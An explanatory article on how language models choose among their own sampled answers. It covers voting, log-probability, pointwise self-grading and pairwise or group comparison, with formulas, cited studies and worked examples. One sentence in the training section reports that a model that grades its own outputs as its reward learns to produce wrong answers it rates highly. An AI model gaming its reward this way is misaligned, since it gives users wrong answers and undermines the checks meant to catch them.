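# How a language model picks among its own answers: scoring each one alone or comparing them

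## Drawing several answers and choosing one

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model normally picks each token at random, so the same question can produce a different answer on every run. Engineers can therefore collect several answers and keep one, as they do with mathematics problems, programs and long computer tasks. They often leave the choice to the model that wrote the answers, which can grade each answer alone or compare two or more. Researchers have run a fair number of experiments on which method picks better, and on when either one beats choosing the most common answer.

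### Where the different answers come from

At every step the model computes a number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns those logits into probabilities, and a setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how spread out the probabilities are. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Drawing several different answers requires a temperature $T$ above zero. If a vocabulary has only two tokens, with logits 2 and 1, the leading token has a 73% chance of being picked at $T=1$, 88% at $T=0.5$ and 62% at $T=2$. At $T=0$ it is always picked, so every run gives the same text.

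The best sampling temperature depends on how many answers one wants. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that a small code-writing model did best at a temperature of 0.2 when it had one attempt and at 0.8 when it had a hundred, because a large pool benefits from variety. The effect of temperature on a single problem can be erratic. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, describe a competition problem that the small open model Qwen3-4B solved in 2 of 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and in none at 0.9.

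### What the pool contains and what comes out of it

One complete answer is a sample, or candidate, and the $N$ samples for one question form the pool. *Pass@1* is the chance that a single sample is correct. *Pass@N* is the chance that at least one of $N$ samples is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each independent try,

$$\text{pass@}N = 1-(1-p)^N,$$

so a problem with $p=0.2$ has a pass@8 of about 83%. The figure for a whole benchmark is the average over its problems, as *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) sets out, and the averaging matters more than it may seem. Imagine one benchmark where the model solves every problem half the time, and another where it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Pass@1 is 50% on both. Pass@8 is above 99% on the benchmark of coin-flips and still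 50% on the other, where extra samples buy nothing.

In practice nobody knows $p$. Chen and colleagues draw $n$ samples per problem, with $n$ at least as large as the $k$ they care about, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the chance that $k$ samples picked at random from the $n$ include a correct one. Putting the measured success rate straight into $1-(1-p)^k$ looks equivalent, but it comes out too low on average.

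*Selection accuracy* is how often the answer chosen from the pool is correct. It cannot exceed pass@N, because a correct answer can be chosen only if the pool contains one. Chen and colleagues therefore interpret pass@k as the score of an oracle, a chooser that already knows the test results. The choice affects the result only on a *mixed problem*, one whose pool holds both correct and incorrect samples. For this reason, *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that judge their own solutions, compares two ways of judging on mixed problems alone.

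A sample usually counts as correct if its final answer matches the key, so with enough tries a model can succeed by luck. When Wu and colleagues went from 1,024 to 13,312 samples on a set of competition problems, the model seemed to solve a few more. They had another model check the reasoning, and the new successes turned out to be guesses. Pass@N at very large $N$ therefore slightly overstates the ceiling.

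### The gap between having an answer and picking it

Terminal-Bench 4 is a benchmark of 66 long tasks in software, science, security and similar fields, which an AI agent carries out by typing commands in a real computer terminal. The agent has up to eight hours for each task. On Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completes 58.2% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 completes 57.9%. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) calculated from the same leaderboard that making five attempts and having a perfect chooser take the best one would add 13.0 points to GPT-6 Astra's score and 20.9 points to Fable 5.1's.

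Adding those gains to the single-attempt scores gives about 71% and 79%, or 47 and 52 of the 66 tasks. A person who ran Fable 5.1 five times on every task would have a working solution to 52 of them, but would submit only about 38 working solutions if they picked among the five answers at random. The difference of 14 tasks is due entirely to selection. The highest single-attempt score on Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* page, which covers newer models, is 67.2%, for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The test runs differ, so the comparison is loose, but either older model with a perfect chooser would score higher than that newer model does in a single attempt.

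The gap also appears outside terminal work. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) reports an average gap of 14.4 points between pass@1 and pass@32 across six models and four benchmarks. It is widest for small models on hard problems and narrowest for strong models that already score near the maximum.

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but it doesn't make the correct one easier to pick out. In *Large Language Monkeys (2024)*, the chance that the pool held a correct sample (pass@N, for a pool of N) kept climbing, while voting and a separately trained scoring model both levelled off at around 100 samples. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, found the same pattern with agents that search, code and use tools. Going from one sample to four raised pass@N by roughly half, but the agents' own verdicts, pairwise comparison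 and voting all lagged behind it, and in some cases accuracy fell as the pool grew. Buvanesh and colleagues gave two open models pools of 128 samples on mathematics, code and puzzles, and had them judge repeatedly until more judging stopped helping. Selection accuracy still ended an average of 14.3 points below pass@128.

### Four ways to choose

**Majority voting**, also called self-consistency, groups the samples by their final answer and returns the most common one. It needs no further calls to the model, but it relies on correct reasoning usually reaching the same answer and mistakes leading to different ones. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that voting over 32 samples scored 66.6% on a set of competition problems, against 51.9% for a single sample, which makes voting a serious baseline. The method requires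 answers that can be matched against each other, which is rarely possible with two different programs.

One way to choose among samples is to use the probabilities the model assigned to each token as it wrote. The chooser averages the logarithms of those probabilities over each sample, which gives a rough measure of how predictable the text was, and returns the sample with the highest average. A plain sum would penalise long answers, since every extra token makes it smaller. This method takes almost no extra computation if the model's operator exposes the probabilities.

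In **pointwise scoring**, the model sees the question with one sample at a time and gives each sample a grade, such as 1 to 10, or a probability that it is correct. The sample with the highest score becomes the answer. The known weakness of this method is that many samples, both right and wrong, tend to get the top grade.

**Comparing samples.** A judge can also be given two or more samples in one prompt and asked to pick the best or grade each one. This is pairwise comparison with two samples and group scoring with more. Seeing the samples together lets the judge look for the step where two solutions diverge, but someone has to decide which samples to compare and how to combine the verdicts.

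Let $x$ be the question and $y_1,\dots,y_N$ the sampled answers. Pointwise scoring grades each sample $y$ alone, giving it a single number $s(x,y)$. A comparison takes $k$ samples together and computes $s(x,y_1,\dots,y_k)$, which returns one number per sample, and the number for $y_1$ may change when $y_2$ changes. Choosing the top-ranked of the $N$ samples by either kind of score is called best-of-$N$. When the model that wrote the samples also judges them, with no outside checker, the procedure is called self-verification.

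### An invented pool of eight

Suppose a model answers a mathematics question eight times, and the right answer is 12. Three samples give 12, four give 18 because of the same mistake, and one gives 7 because of a different mistake.

| Sample | Final answer | Correct? | Mean log-probability per token | Grade when judged alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 12 | yes | −0.34 | 10 |
| y2 | 18 | no | −0.25 | 10 |
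| y3 | 18 | no | −0.31 | 10 |
| y4 | 12 | yes | −0.22 | 10 |
| y5 | 18 | no | −0.29 | 9 |
| y6 | 12 | yes | −0.38 | 8 |
| y7 | 7 | no | −0.47 | 4 |
| y8 | 18 | no | −0.27 | 10 |

Counting returns 18, by four votes to three to one. It is wrong, and it would be wrong every time with this pool.

Choosing by probability selects y4, which scores −0.22 and is correct. Its margin over y2 is only 0.03, so a slightly different wording of y4 could have led to a wrong choice.

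Grading each sample alone gives five of them a ten. Two of those five are correct and three are wrong, so breaking the tie at random gives a correct answer 40% of the time. The grades are useful only for ruling out y7.

For comparison, suppose the samples play a knockout: y1 against y2, y3 against y4, y5 against y8, y6 against y7, and then the winners against each other. Because y5 and y8 share the same mistake, a wrong sample advances from that pair whatever the judge decides. A judge that is right about every pair of one correct and one incorrect sample will still end with 12. If it is right about such pairs 80% of the time, with independent errors, the knockout returns a correct sample about 88% of the time. If the judge flips a coin, that falls to 37.5%, the same as picking a sample at random. Assuming independence is optimistic here, since a judge that misses the mistake behind 18 once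 will probably miss it again.

Buvanesh and colleagues describe a Harvard–MIT mathematics contest question on which 45 of 128 samples were correct but 67 agreed on a single wrong answer, so the vote selected that answer.

### Share of headroom recovered

Raw selection accuracy is hard to compare between experiments, because a chooser looks good whenever the model was good to begin with. A fairer measure asks how much of the available gain the chooser captured:

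$$\text{share of headroom recovered}=\frac{\text{selection accuracy}-\text{pass@1}}{\text{pass@}N-\text{pass@1}}.$$

If pass@1 is 50%, pass@N is 80% and selection accuracy is 65%, selection gains 15 of the 30 percentage points between pass@1 and pass@N, a share of one half. The share is zero for random picking and one for the oracle.

On the invented pool, a random pick is right 37.5% of the time and the oracle is always right. Grading alone recovers (40 − 37.5)/62.5, or 4%, of the headroom, and the knockout with the 80% judge recovers about 82%. Counting's share is minus 60%. A negative share means that the chooser did worse than a random pick, which accuracy figures alone can hide.

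In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a code model solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems with one sample. Choosing among a hundred samples by mean log-probability raised that to 44.5%, while an oracle that picked a correct sample whenever there was one reached 77.5%. Choosing by log-probability therefore recovered 6.8 of the possible 39.8 points, or about 17%. This measure is noisy when pass@1 and pass@N are close, because an error of a point or two is then large relative to the gap between them. It also leaves out the compute used for judging.

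### Why the model has to judge for itself

A benchmark always has an oracle, because somebody wrote an answer key or a test suite beforehand, but most users have neither. Chen and colleagues gave the example of a tool that completes a programmer's code as they type. It has no tests to run and should show one suggestion, since a list of a hundred would be useless. An agent that has researched a question on the web in four different ways and written four different reports also has no answer key for choosing among them. Without an outside check, a person or a model has to judge the samples, and the model that wrote them is already available to do so.

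The same ability matters in training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a reward, and a language model's grades can serve as that reward. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, used grades this way to train an open model on mathematics, and it needed about 10% fewer examples than it otherwise would have. If the model being trained also does the grading, it learns to give the wrong answers that it rates highly more often.

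## Scoring each answer on its own

A judge can produce the pointwise score $s(x,y)$ in several ways. An early method is to ask the judge whether the answer is right and use the probability of "yes" as the score. Later methods average several verdicts, ask for a grade, or average all possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one.

### The probability of "True"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tried the early method on a series of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The model first answered a question. A second prompt repeated the question, presented the answer as a proposal, and asked whether it was (A) True or (B) False. The model did not write any reasoning at this point. The researchers simply read off the probability it gave to "(A)" as the next piece of text, and called this P(True):

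$$s(x,y)=P(\text{True})=p_\theta(\text{(A)}\mid x,\,y,\,\text{“true or false?”}).$$

Such a score is *calibrated* if about 70% of the answers that receive a score of 70% are correct, and likewise at every other level. P(True) was poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples, and it stayed close to 50% for typical samples. Twenty worked examples improved calibration a good deal, but they improved the score's ability to separate correct answers from incorrect ones much less.

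For choosing among samples, separation is what counts. A score that squeezes every sample between 45% and 55% picks the same winner as one that spreads the same ranking from 0% to 100%. Calibration starts to matter when someone compares the score with a fixed threshold, for example to reject every sample in the pool. (P(True) also improved when the prompt showed the model some of its other samples, but then the score is no longer purely pointwise.)

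The models were worse at judging their own samples than samples from smaller models. Even so, answers with a P(True) above 50% were correct much more often than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size.

### Averaging yes/no verdicts

P(True) gives the model no room to work through a long solution before judging it. Many later judges write out a check first and then end with "correct" or "incorrect". The verdict now depends on which reasoning the model happened to write, so one run can accept a sample that the next run rejects. The usual remedy is to run the check $K$ times and average. If $v_k$ is 1 when run $k$ accepts the sample and 0 when it rejects it, the score is

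$$s(x,y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k .$$

A sample's score is the fraction of verdicts that accept it, which estimates how often the judge would accept it over a very large number of runs. Five verdicts allow only six different scores, so ties are common. Fifty verdicts allow 51 but require ten times as many runs of the judge.

### A grade from 1 to 10

A grade gives more information from a single call than a yes or no. Singh and colleagues had their pointwise judge give grades. For programs, their prompt told the model to trace the code by hand on test cases, write out its reasoning, and finish with a whole number, where 10 meant correct and robust, 5 borderline, and 1 incorrect. For mathematics, only the final answer counted, and 10 meant certainly correct, 8 very likely correct, and 5 uncertain. The mathematics scale amounts to a coarse probability, while the programming scale mixes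 correctness with robustness, so a 7 does not mean the same thing on both.

If the judge always gives its most likely grade, the score is

$$s(x,y)=\arg\max_{g\in\{1,\dots,10\}} p_\theta(g\mid x,y).$$

At a temperature above zero, the judge instead samples a grade from the same distribution. In both cases the score is a single whole number, so it doesn't show how likely the other grades were.

### The mean in place of the most likely grade

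The hidden information is easy to recover if the model's operator exposes the probabilities. The score becomes the average of all possible grades, each weighted by its probability:

$$s(x,y)=\sum_{g=1}^{10} g\;p_\theta(g\mid x,y).$$

In the invented pool of eight answers, y1 and y2 both got a 10 when judged alone. The judge's probabilities might have been as follows.

| Sample | Correct? | Grade 10 | Grade 9 | Grade 8 | Grade 4 | Most likely grade | Mean |
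|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | yes | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 10 | 9.6 |
| y2 | no | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 | 10 | 8.0 |

The most likely grade is 10 for both answers, but the judge had a 30% chance of giving y2 a 4, which lowers y2's mean. Taking the mean would not help if the judge had missed the mistake in y2 completely, because y2's mean would then be as high as y1's or higher, and y2 could be chosen.

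Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how often a judge's doubt between grades is informative. They used pairs of responses in which people had marked one as better, and had model judges grade each response alone from 1 to 9. On a benchmark of 2,985 pairs, using the mean grade instead of the most likely one raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%. It raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 72.2% to 79.3%. Most of the room for improvement was in pairs whose most likely grades tied, which made up 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. On those pairs, the mean favoured the better response 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama.

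Using a finer scale did not reduce ties. With 99 possible grades, Llama still gave both answers the same grade in 24% of pairs and GPT-4o in 20%, slightly more than before, presumably because the judges kept using the same few numbers.

In the same experiments, when the judge wrote a short explanation before grading, its distribution over grades became much narrower, which left less information for the mean to capture. Llama's accuracy with the mean was 72.7% with an explanation and 79.3% without one. These judges were grading text from other sources, so we can't conclude that a model should skip the reasoning when it checks its own mathematics. But the result suggests that the mean adds least after a long written check, when the model has nearly settled on a grade.

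Kwok and colleagues get around this by averaging over several written checks as well. With $K$ repeated runs and $C$ separate criteria (such as whether the output has the right format), their score is

$$s(x,y)=\frac{1}{KC}\sum_{k,\,c} m_{k,c}(x,y),$$

where $m_{k,c}(x,y)$ is the mean grade, computed as above, from run $k$ on criterion $c$. It can differ from run to run because the written check does. They used letters for the grades, which makes it possible to read the probabilities on a 20-level scale.

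One of their cases shows how rounding to a whole grade can hide a difference between two answers. An agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. Two runs both produced a faster query, but only one compared its output with the original query's output on the real database. In its written reasoning, the judge described the difference in mild terms such as "slightly cleaner", and it usually gave both runs the same grade. Over 100 repetitions on a 1-to-5 scale, the most likely grades favoured the correct run 12 times and tied 88 times. The mean grades never tied and favoured the correct run 69 times, or 77 times on the 20-level scale.

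A fair baseline settles each tie with a coin toss, which would have made the whole-number judge right about 56 times. Compared with that, using the mean gained about 13 runs in 100, and the finer scale gained another 8. The judge was a different model from the one that did the task, and it saw both runs in one prompt, so this case is better evidence for using the mean than for having a model score its own answers one at a time.

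Some operators do not expose token probabilities. A user can still estimate the same mean by sampling the grade several times at a temperature of 1 and averaging the results, but this takes more calls.

### Two hundred samples, fifty verdicts each

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, took averaged verdicts much further than most people could afford to. They worked with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, which both answered the questions and judged the answers. For each question the procedure ran as follows:

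1. The model wrote 200 samples at a high temperature of 1.5.
2. For each sample, the model started 50 separate checks. Each check first rewrote the sample as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, then went through it looking for errors, and ended with a verdict of correct or incorrect.
3. The average of the 50 verdicts became the sample's score, and the highest score won.

The full version adds a round of pairwise comparisons when the top scores are nearly equal. Without that round, scoring solved 7 of the 15 questions on a competition mathematics exam, compared with 1 for a single attempt. It also raised the number solved from 63 to 94 on a set of 140 logic puzzles and similar reasoning questions, and from 426 to 457 on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Each result comes from a single run, because repeating the runs would have been too expensive, and one lucky answer on a 15-question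 exam raises the score by almost seven percentage points.

One exam question shows how well the scores can work. Only one of the 200 samples reached the correct answer, 601, and it scored 98%. The most common answer, which was wrong, appeared in 124 samples and scored no more than 36%. The second-highest score, 76%, went to another wrong answer, so a less thorough judge could easily have chosen that answer.

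Zhao and colleagues also found that the judge's choices improved as the pool grew, even when they counted only questions with at least one correct sample. They attribute this to a bigger pool being more likely to include a correct solution that is also clearly written, which makes it easier to confirm. However, every extra wrong sample is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. The improvement does not always hold in other settings, since the agents that Li and colleagues tested sometimes chose worse from larger pools.

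The rewriting step rests on a similar idea. Working step by step helps a model find an answer, but the resulting text is hard to check because it mixes claims with false starts. To test the effect of rewriting, Zhao and colleagues removed the instruction to rewrite and measured how often the judge made each kind of mistake.

| Test set | Checks | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
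|---|---|---|---|
| 54 hard problems from the MATH benchmark | with rewriting | 14% | 17% |
| 54 hard problems from the MATH benchmark | without rewriting | 16% | 18% |
| 6 competition problems | with rewriting | 7% | 7% |
| 6 competition problems | without rewriting | 11% | 12% |

The benefit is small on the larger set. It looks bigger on the competition problems, but that comparison covers only 120 answers to six questions. Splitting a solution into pieces and checking each piece in its own conversation did worse than either version on MATH, rejecting 19% of correct answers and accepting 23% of wrong ones.

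Judging accounts for nearly all the cost. Each check produces about 13,000 tokens, so one question needs $200\times50\times13{,}000$, or 130 million tokens. At the 2024 price of about \$5 per million, that is roughly \$650 per question and almost \$10,000 for the 15-question exam. A preliminary round of 10 verdicts per sample lets the procedure drop samples that average below 0.2 and keep at most 15 samples with the same final answer, which cuts the cost to about \$200 per question. Using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge cuts it to about \$12, but the model is then no longer judging its own work.

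### When most samples get full marks

Few users will generate 50 verdicts per sample. With one grade per sample, the typical problem is *saturation*, where most samples get the top grade and so can't be ranked against each other.

In an example from Singh and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote 16 programs for one problem and graded each one alone. The task was to give each group in a list the first element whose value divides the group's size. Four programs were correct. The model gave 10 out of 10 to twelve programs, nine of them wrong, and gave one of the correct programs only 3. The procedure broke the tie by taking the first of the tied programs. That program tried every element for every group, which worked on the small examples but was too slow for the large inputs in the hidden tests.

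Picking at random among the twelve top-graded programs would have succeeded 25% of the time, the same as picking at random among all sixteen. The grades therefore did not improve the odds of choosing a correct program on this problem.

Breaking ties by list position can make the judge look better or worse than it is. On another problem, all 16 programs got a 10 and only one was correct, but it was picked because it came first in the list. On a third, 14 programs were correct and 15 got a 10, but the first in the list was incorrect because it checked the wrong character at the edge of a substring. A random tie-break would have picked a correct program 14 times in 15.

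The pointwise judge in this study gave each sample a single whole-number grade, so these cases do not show how the mean or repeated grading would have done. Either might have separated some of the samples tied at 10, but neither is likely to help when the judge grades a wrong answer above a correct one. On a harder problem, for example, the judge gave the two correct programs a 3 and a 4 and gave a wrong program a 6.

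### When wrong answers pass

Yes/no judging can also saturate, with the judge accepting every answer, and this can be hard to notice. In Reflexion, a model answers a question and then judges its own answer. If the verdict is "incorrect", it writes a short reflection on what went wrong and tries again. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested this method with Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. The model judged all of its answers correct, so it never retried. It approved 39 wrong answers on the easier benchmark, where its accuracy was 74%, and 81 on the harder one, where its accuracy was 46%.

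Reflexion made only a single attempt, so it used few tokens and scored about as high as a single attempt would. Anyone looking only at accuracy and token use would have thought it was doing well. The 3-billion-parameter version of the model accepted its first answer less often, on 77% of the easier questions and 31% of the harder ones.

The prompt may explain part of this. It asked for the word CORRECT or INCORRECT first and one sentence of reasoning afterwards, so the model had to give its verdict before it checked anything. Mirzaei notes that another wording might have produced more rejections. The model may also have assigned CORRECT a different probability for each answer even though it always wrote the same word, and a score like P(True) would have captured those differences.

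Larger models are lenient too. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks, with each judge reasoning about one answer at a time before its verdict. They were interested in a simple use of such verdicts: keep drawing samples until the judge accepts one. Suppose a model is right with probability $p$, and its judge accepts a share $a$ of correct answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones. With unlimited attempts, the chance that the accepted answer is correct is

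$$\frac{a\,p}{a\,p+b\,(1-p)}.$$

With $p=0.4$ and $a=0.95$, an accepted answer is correct 76% of the time if the judge accepts 20% of wrong answers, but only 51% of the time if it accepts 60% of them. If the judge accepts everything, as the 1.5B model did, the figure is 40%, the same as without judging.

Models that solved more problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. In the two Qwen families that could be compared before and after training for reasoning, the training made models reject fewer of their own correct answers but accept more of their wrong ones, and the gain from self-verification shrank. Lu and colleagues suspect that models trained this way already check their work while solving. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models, compared with 1–2% for two older families. If a model misses a mistake on the first check,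 it may well miss it again on the second.

The same imbalance appears when models check their own answers to questions about medical images. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that the odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. At that ratio, for example, a judge that rejects 5% of correct answers would accept about 75% of wrong ones.

### What judging alone does well

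Despite these failures, pointwise scoring has practical advantages. It needs one call per sample, so 16 samples take 16 calls and 200 samples take 200. Comparing every pair once takes 120 calls for 16 samples and 19,900 for 200. Comparison methods can skip most of those pairs, but they often work in rounds, and each round depends on the results of the last. Pointwise calls do not depend on each other, so with enough hardware they can all run at the same time, and a sample that arrives late needs only its own grade.

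The prompts are also shorter, which matters when each sample is long. In a separate test, Mirzaei put eight solutions into one prompt and asked the model to pick the best. At first, 151 of these requests failed because the solutions did not fit in the available space. Most of the failures were on harder problems, which had longer solutions.

Scoring each answer on its own also keeps its position in a list from affecting its score. When the 1.5B model had to choose among eight solutions, it picked the first one about three-quarters of the time.

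A pointwise score can also let a system *abstain*, which means returning no answer when every sample looks bad. A user sets a threshold, and if no sample reaches it, the system can draw more samples or pass the question to a person. The preliminary round used by Zhao and colleagues works this way for individual samples. The threshold's usefulness depends on how well the judge scores, and with Qwen2.5-1.5B as the judge, the system would never have abstained.

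A judge that only picks the best of several samples always returns one of them, even if all are wrong. Adding a "none of these" option worked badly for Kadavath and colleagues. When they replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", their largest model chose it too rarely and its accuracy fell sharply. Including 20 worked examples in the prompt did not solve the problem. A comparison that also grades each sample can still reject them all if every grade falls below a threshold.

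## Judging answers side by side

Prompts that show the judge more than one sample differ in how many samples they include and in what the judge has to return.

### Six formats

The table shows what each format costs and returns when a judge goes through a pool of 16 samples once.

| What the judge does | Samples to judge per prompt | Calls for 16 samples | What comes back | Can it reject every sample? |
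|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades one sample, with others listed for reference | 1 | 16 | 16 probabilities | yes |
| Picks the better of two | 2 | 8 | 8 winners | no |
| Grades both of two | 2 | 8 | 16 grades | yes |
| Grades a group of four | 4 | 4 | 16 grades | yes |
| Picks the best from a list | 16 | 1 | 1 winner | no |
| Picks the sample most consistent with the rest | 16 | 1 | 1 winner | no |

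The smallest change to pointwise scoring is to show the judge other samples for reference. Kadavath and colleagues drew five samples for each question, listed all five as "brainstormed ideas", and asked whether one of them was true. In their example, the question asks who the third president of the United States was. The list contains James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington, and the judge has to rate Monroe. The output is still a probability for a single sample, so a user can compare it with a threshold.

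The list improved the scores a good deal on trivia, arithmetic and other tasks with short answers, but less on programs and worked mathematics problems. This may be because agreement is easier to see among short answers. In the example, Jefferson appears twice, which gives the judge something close to a vote. It is harder to tell which of five different programs agree.

Zhao and colleagues settled close calls by having their model pick the better of two answers. When the three highest-scoring samples were within five percentage points of each other and gave different final answers, the model compared each pair 100 times. Each time, it identified where the two solutions diverged, decided which was right at each point, and named a winner. A single comparison doesn't show whether the winner was clearly better or only slightly less bad. Repeating the comparison recovers some of this information,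 since 95 wins out of 100 indicate a clearer preference than 52 do.

Singh and colleagues instead had the judge grade both samples from 1 to 10 in the same response. The first sample wins whether the grades are 10 and 2 or 6 and 5, but the margin is larger in the first case, and a ranking method can later use that margin as a weight. The judge can also reject both samples by giving them both low grades.

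They argue for grading samples together because separate grades have no common scale. A model that gives one sample an 8 and another a 7 in separate calls may have graded more strictly the second time. They support this with the statistics of choice, where data on which options people prefer can rank the options but cannot determine the absolute quality of each. This is more of an analogy than a proof, because a judge could in principle apply the same standard in every call. However, the saturated grades in the previous section suggest that models often do not apply a useful standard.

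Buvanesh and colleagues extend joint grading to a group of solutions, usually four. Their prompt tells the judge to compare and contrast the solutions, work through its checks, and then grade each solution from 1 to 10. One call returns four grades, which rank six pairs. A solution's grade can change with the others in its group, so they regroup the pool at random several times and average each solution's grades.

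### Picking one from a long list

*GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin et al., 2025) gives the judge up to 16 solutions at once and asks for the best. The prompt tells the judge to sort the solutions by final answer, explain contradictions between the answers, and eliminate solutions with clear errors. The judge then compares the rest on qualities such as clarity and efficiency, and ends with the number of one solution. Its written analysis may discuss every solution, but the procedure uses only that number, so it doesn't record whether another solution came close.

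Reasoning models write such long solutions that 16 of them would not fit in one prompt, so the judge reads summaries. QwQ-32B, one of the two models in these tests, can handle 40,960 tokens in total, including its own response. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem with the summaries in an earlier version of GenSelect. Some of those that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for its own solutions contained only the final answer, which leaves a judge with no reasoning to compare. The team had a different model write four new summaries of each solution, threw out any that changed the final answer, and kept the longest.

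In early tests, Toshniwal and colleagues saw no significant benefit from showing the judge complete solutions instead of summaries, although a judge cannot catch a mistake that the summary leaves out.

Comparing more answers at a time requires far fewer comparisons. Reducing 64 samples to one takes 63 comparisons over six rounds when the model compares pairs, but only five comparisons over two rounds when it compares 16 at a time. QwQ-32B's accuracy on 256 competition problems barely changed with list length, staying between 72.1% and 72.6% whether it compared 2, 4, 8 or 16 solutions at a time.

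Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, also put all the samples into one prompt, but they asked the model to pick the response most consistent with the others instead of deciding which was correct. Universal self-consistency was meant to allow a form of majority voting on tasks where a program can't tell whether two answers match. One question asks for a list of names or similar items, and no two samples give the same list. The model chose the sample whose items appeared most often in the others.

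When a model was shown eight of its own answers to each question and asked to pick the one most consistent with the rest, its accuracy came within a point of ordinary voting on two mathematics benchmarks. On database queries it scored 45.5%, against 45.6% for a method that runs every query and groups the ones with matching results. The model's choice matched the majority vote more often than it was correct, so judging agreement seems easier than judging correctness.

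Like voting, choosing the most consistent answer fails when the most common answer is a mistake. On the invented pool of eight answers, a judge that always found the most consistent answer would return one of the four samples that say 18. The judge can also use a different criterion. For summaries of long government reports, Chen and colleagues asked for the most detailed response instead of the most consistent one, and overlap with a human expert's wording rose from 40.2 to 42.4 on a standard 100-point measure.

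It is also hard to know how carefully the model compares the samples. In two examples of universal self-consistency from *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025), the model went through the responses step by step for a mathematics problem but jumped straight to a conclusion for a programming problem. The method also adds delay because the samples arrive in a new prompt. The model has to process them all again and cannot reuse the computation from writing them, as *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) points out.

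### Disagreement shows where to look

Zhao and colleagues offer the main explanation for why comparison should help. Models often miss a mistake when they have to search a whole solution for it, but they do better when they know where to look. If two samples contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, so the point where they disagree is a good place to start looking for a mistake.

A problem from the February 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament shows how this can work. It is the one mentioned earlier, on which a wrong answer won the vote with 67 of 128 samples. The task is to find the smallest possible value of $xyz$ for positive real numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$ that satisfy $x^{\log_2(yz)} = 2^8\cdot 3^4$, $y^{\log_2(zx)} = 2^9\cdot 3^6$ and $z^{\log_2(xy)} = 2^5\cdot 3^{10}$.

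Write $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the base-2 logarithms of $x$, $y$ and $z$, and $L$ for $\log_2 3$. Taking logarithms of the three equations gives

$$a(b+c)=8+4L,\qquad b(c+a)=9+6L,\qquad c(a+b)=5+10L.$$

The sum of the left-hand sides is $2(ab+bc+ca)$, so $ab+bc+ca=11+10L$. Subtracting each equation from this leaves

$$bc=3+6L,\qquad ca=2+4L,\qquad ab=6.$$

The product of these three is $(abc)^2=36(1+2L)^2$, so $abc$ can be positive or negative. The positive root gives $a=2$, $b=3$ and $c=1+2L$, so $x=4$, $y=8$, $z=18$ and their product is 576. The negative root reverses the sign of all three logarithms, giving $x=\tfrac14$, $y=\tfrac18$, $z=\tfrac1{18}$ and a product of $\tfrac1{576}$. Both sets satisfy the original equations, so the correct answer is the smaller product, $\tfrac1{576}$.

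The common wrong solution assumes that $x$, $y$ and $z$ are all greater than 1, although the problem requires only that they be positive. This assumption makes the logarithms positive and so rules out the negative root. A judge that checks the result by putting 4, 8 and 18 back into the equations will find that they satisfy all of them.

Buvanesh and colleagues took one of these wrong solutions, written by the open model GPT-OSS-20B, and had the same model grade it 20 times alone and 20 times in random groups of four. Graded alone, the solution got a 10 in 19 trials, with a mean of 9.95. In groups, it got a 1 or a 2 in 17 trials, and its mean fell to 2.60.

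In one of the group trials, the judge rejected the answer given by most of the solutions in its prompt. Three solutions answered 576 and the fourth answered 1/576. The judge first compared the final answers and checked whether the smaller one was possible. It noted that a logarithm of −2 gives $x=\tfrac14$, which is positive, and that nothing in the problem requires numbers above 1. After checking that the negative values satisfy the equations, it gave the three wrong solutions a 1 and the correct one a 10.

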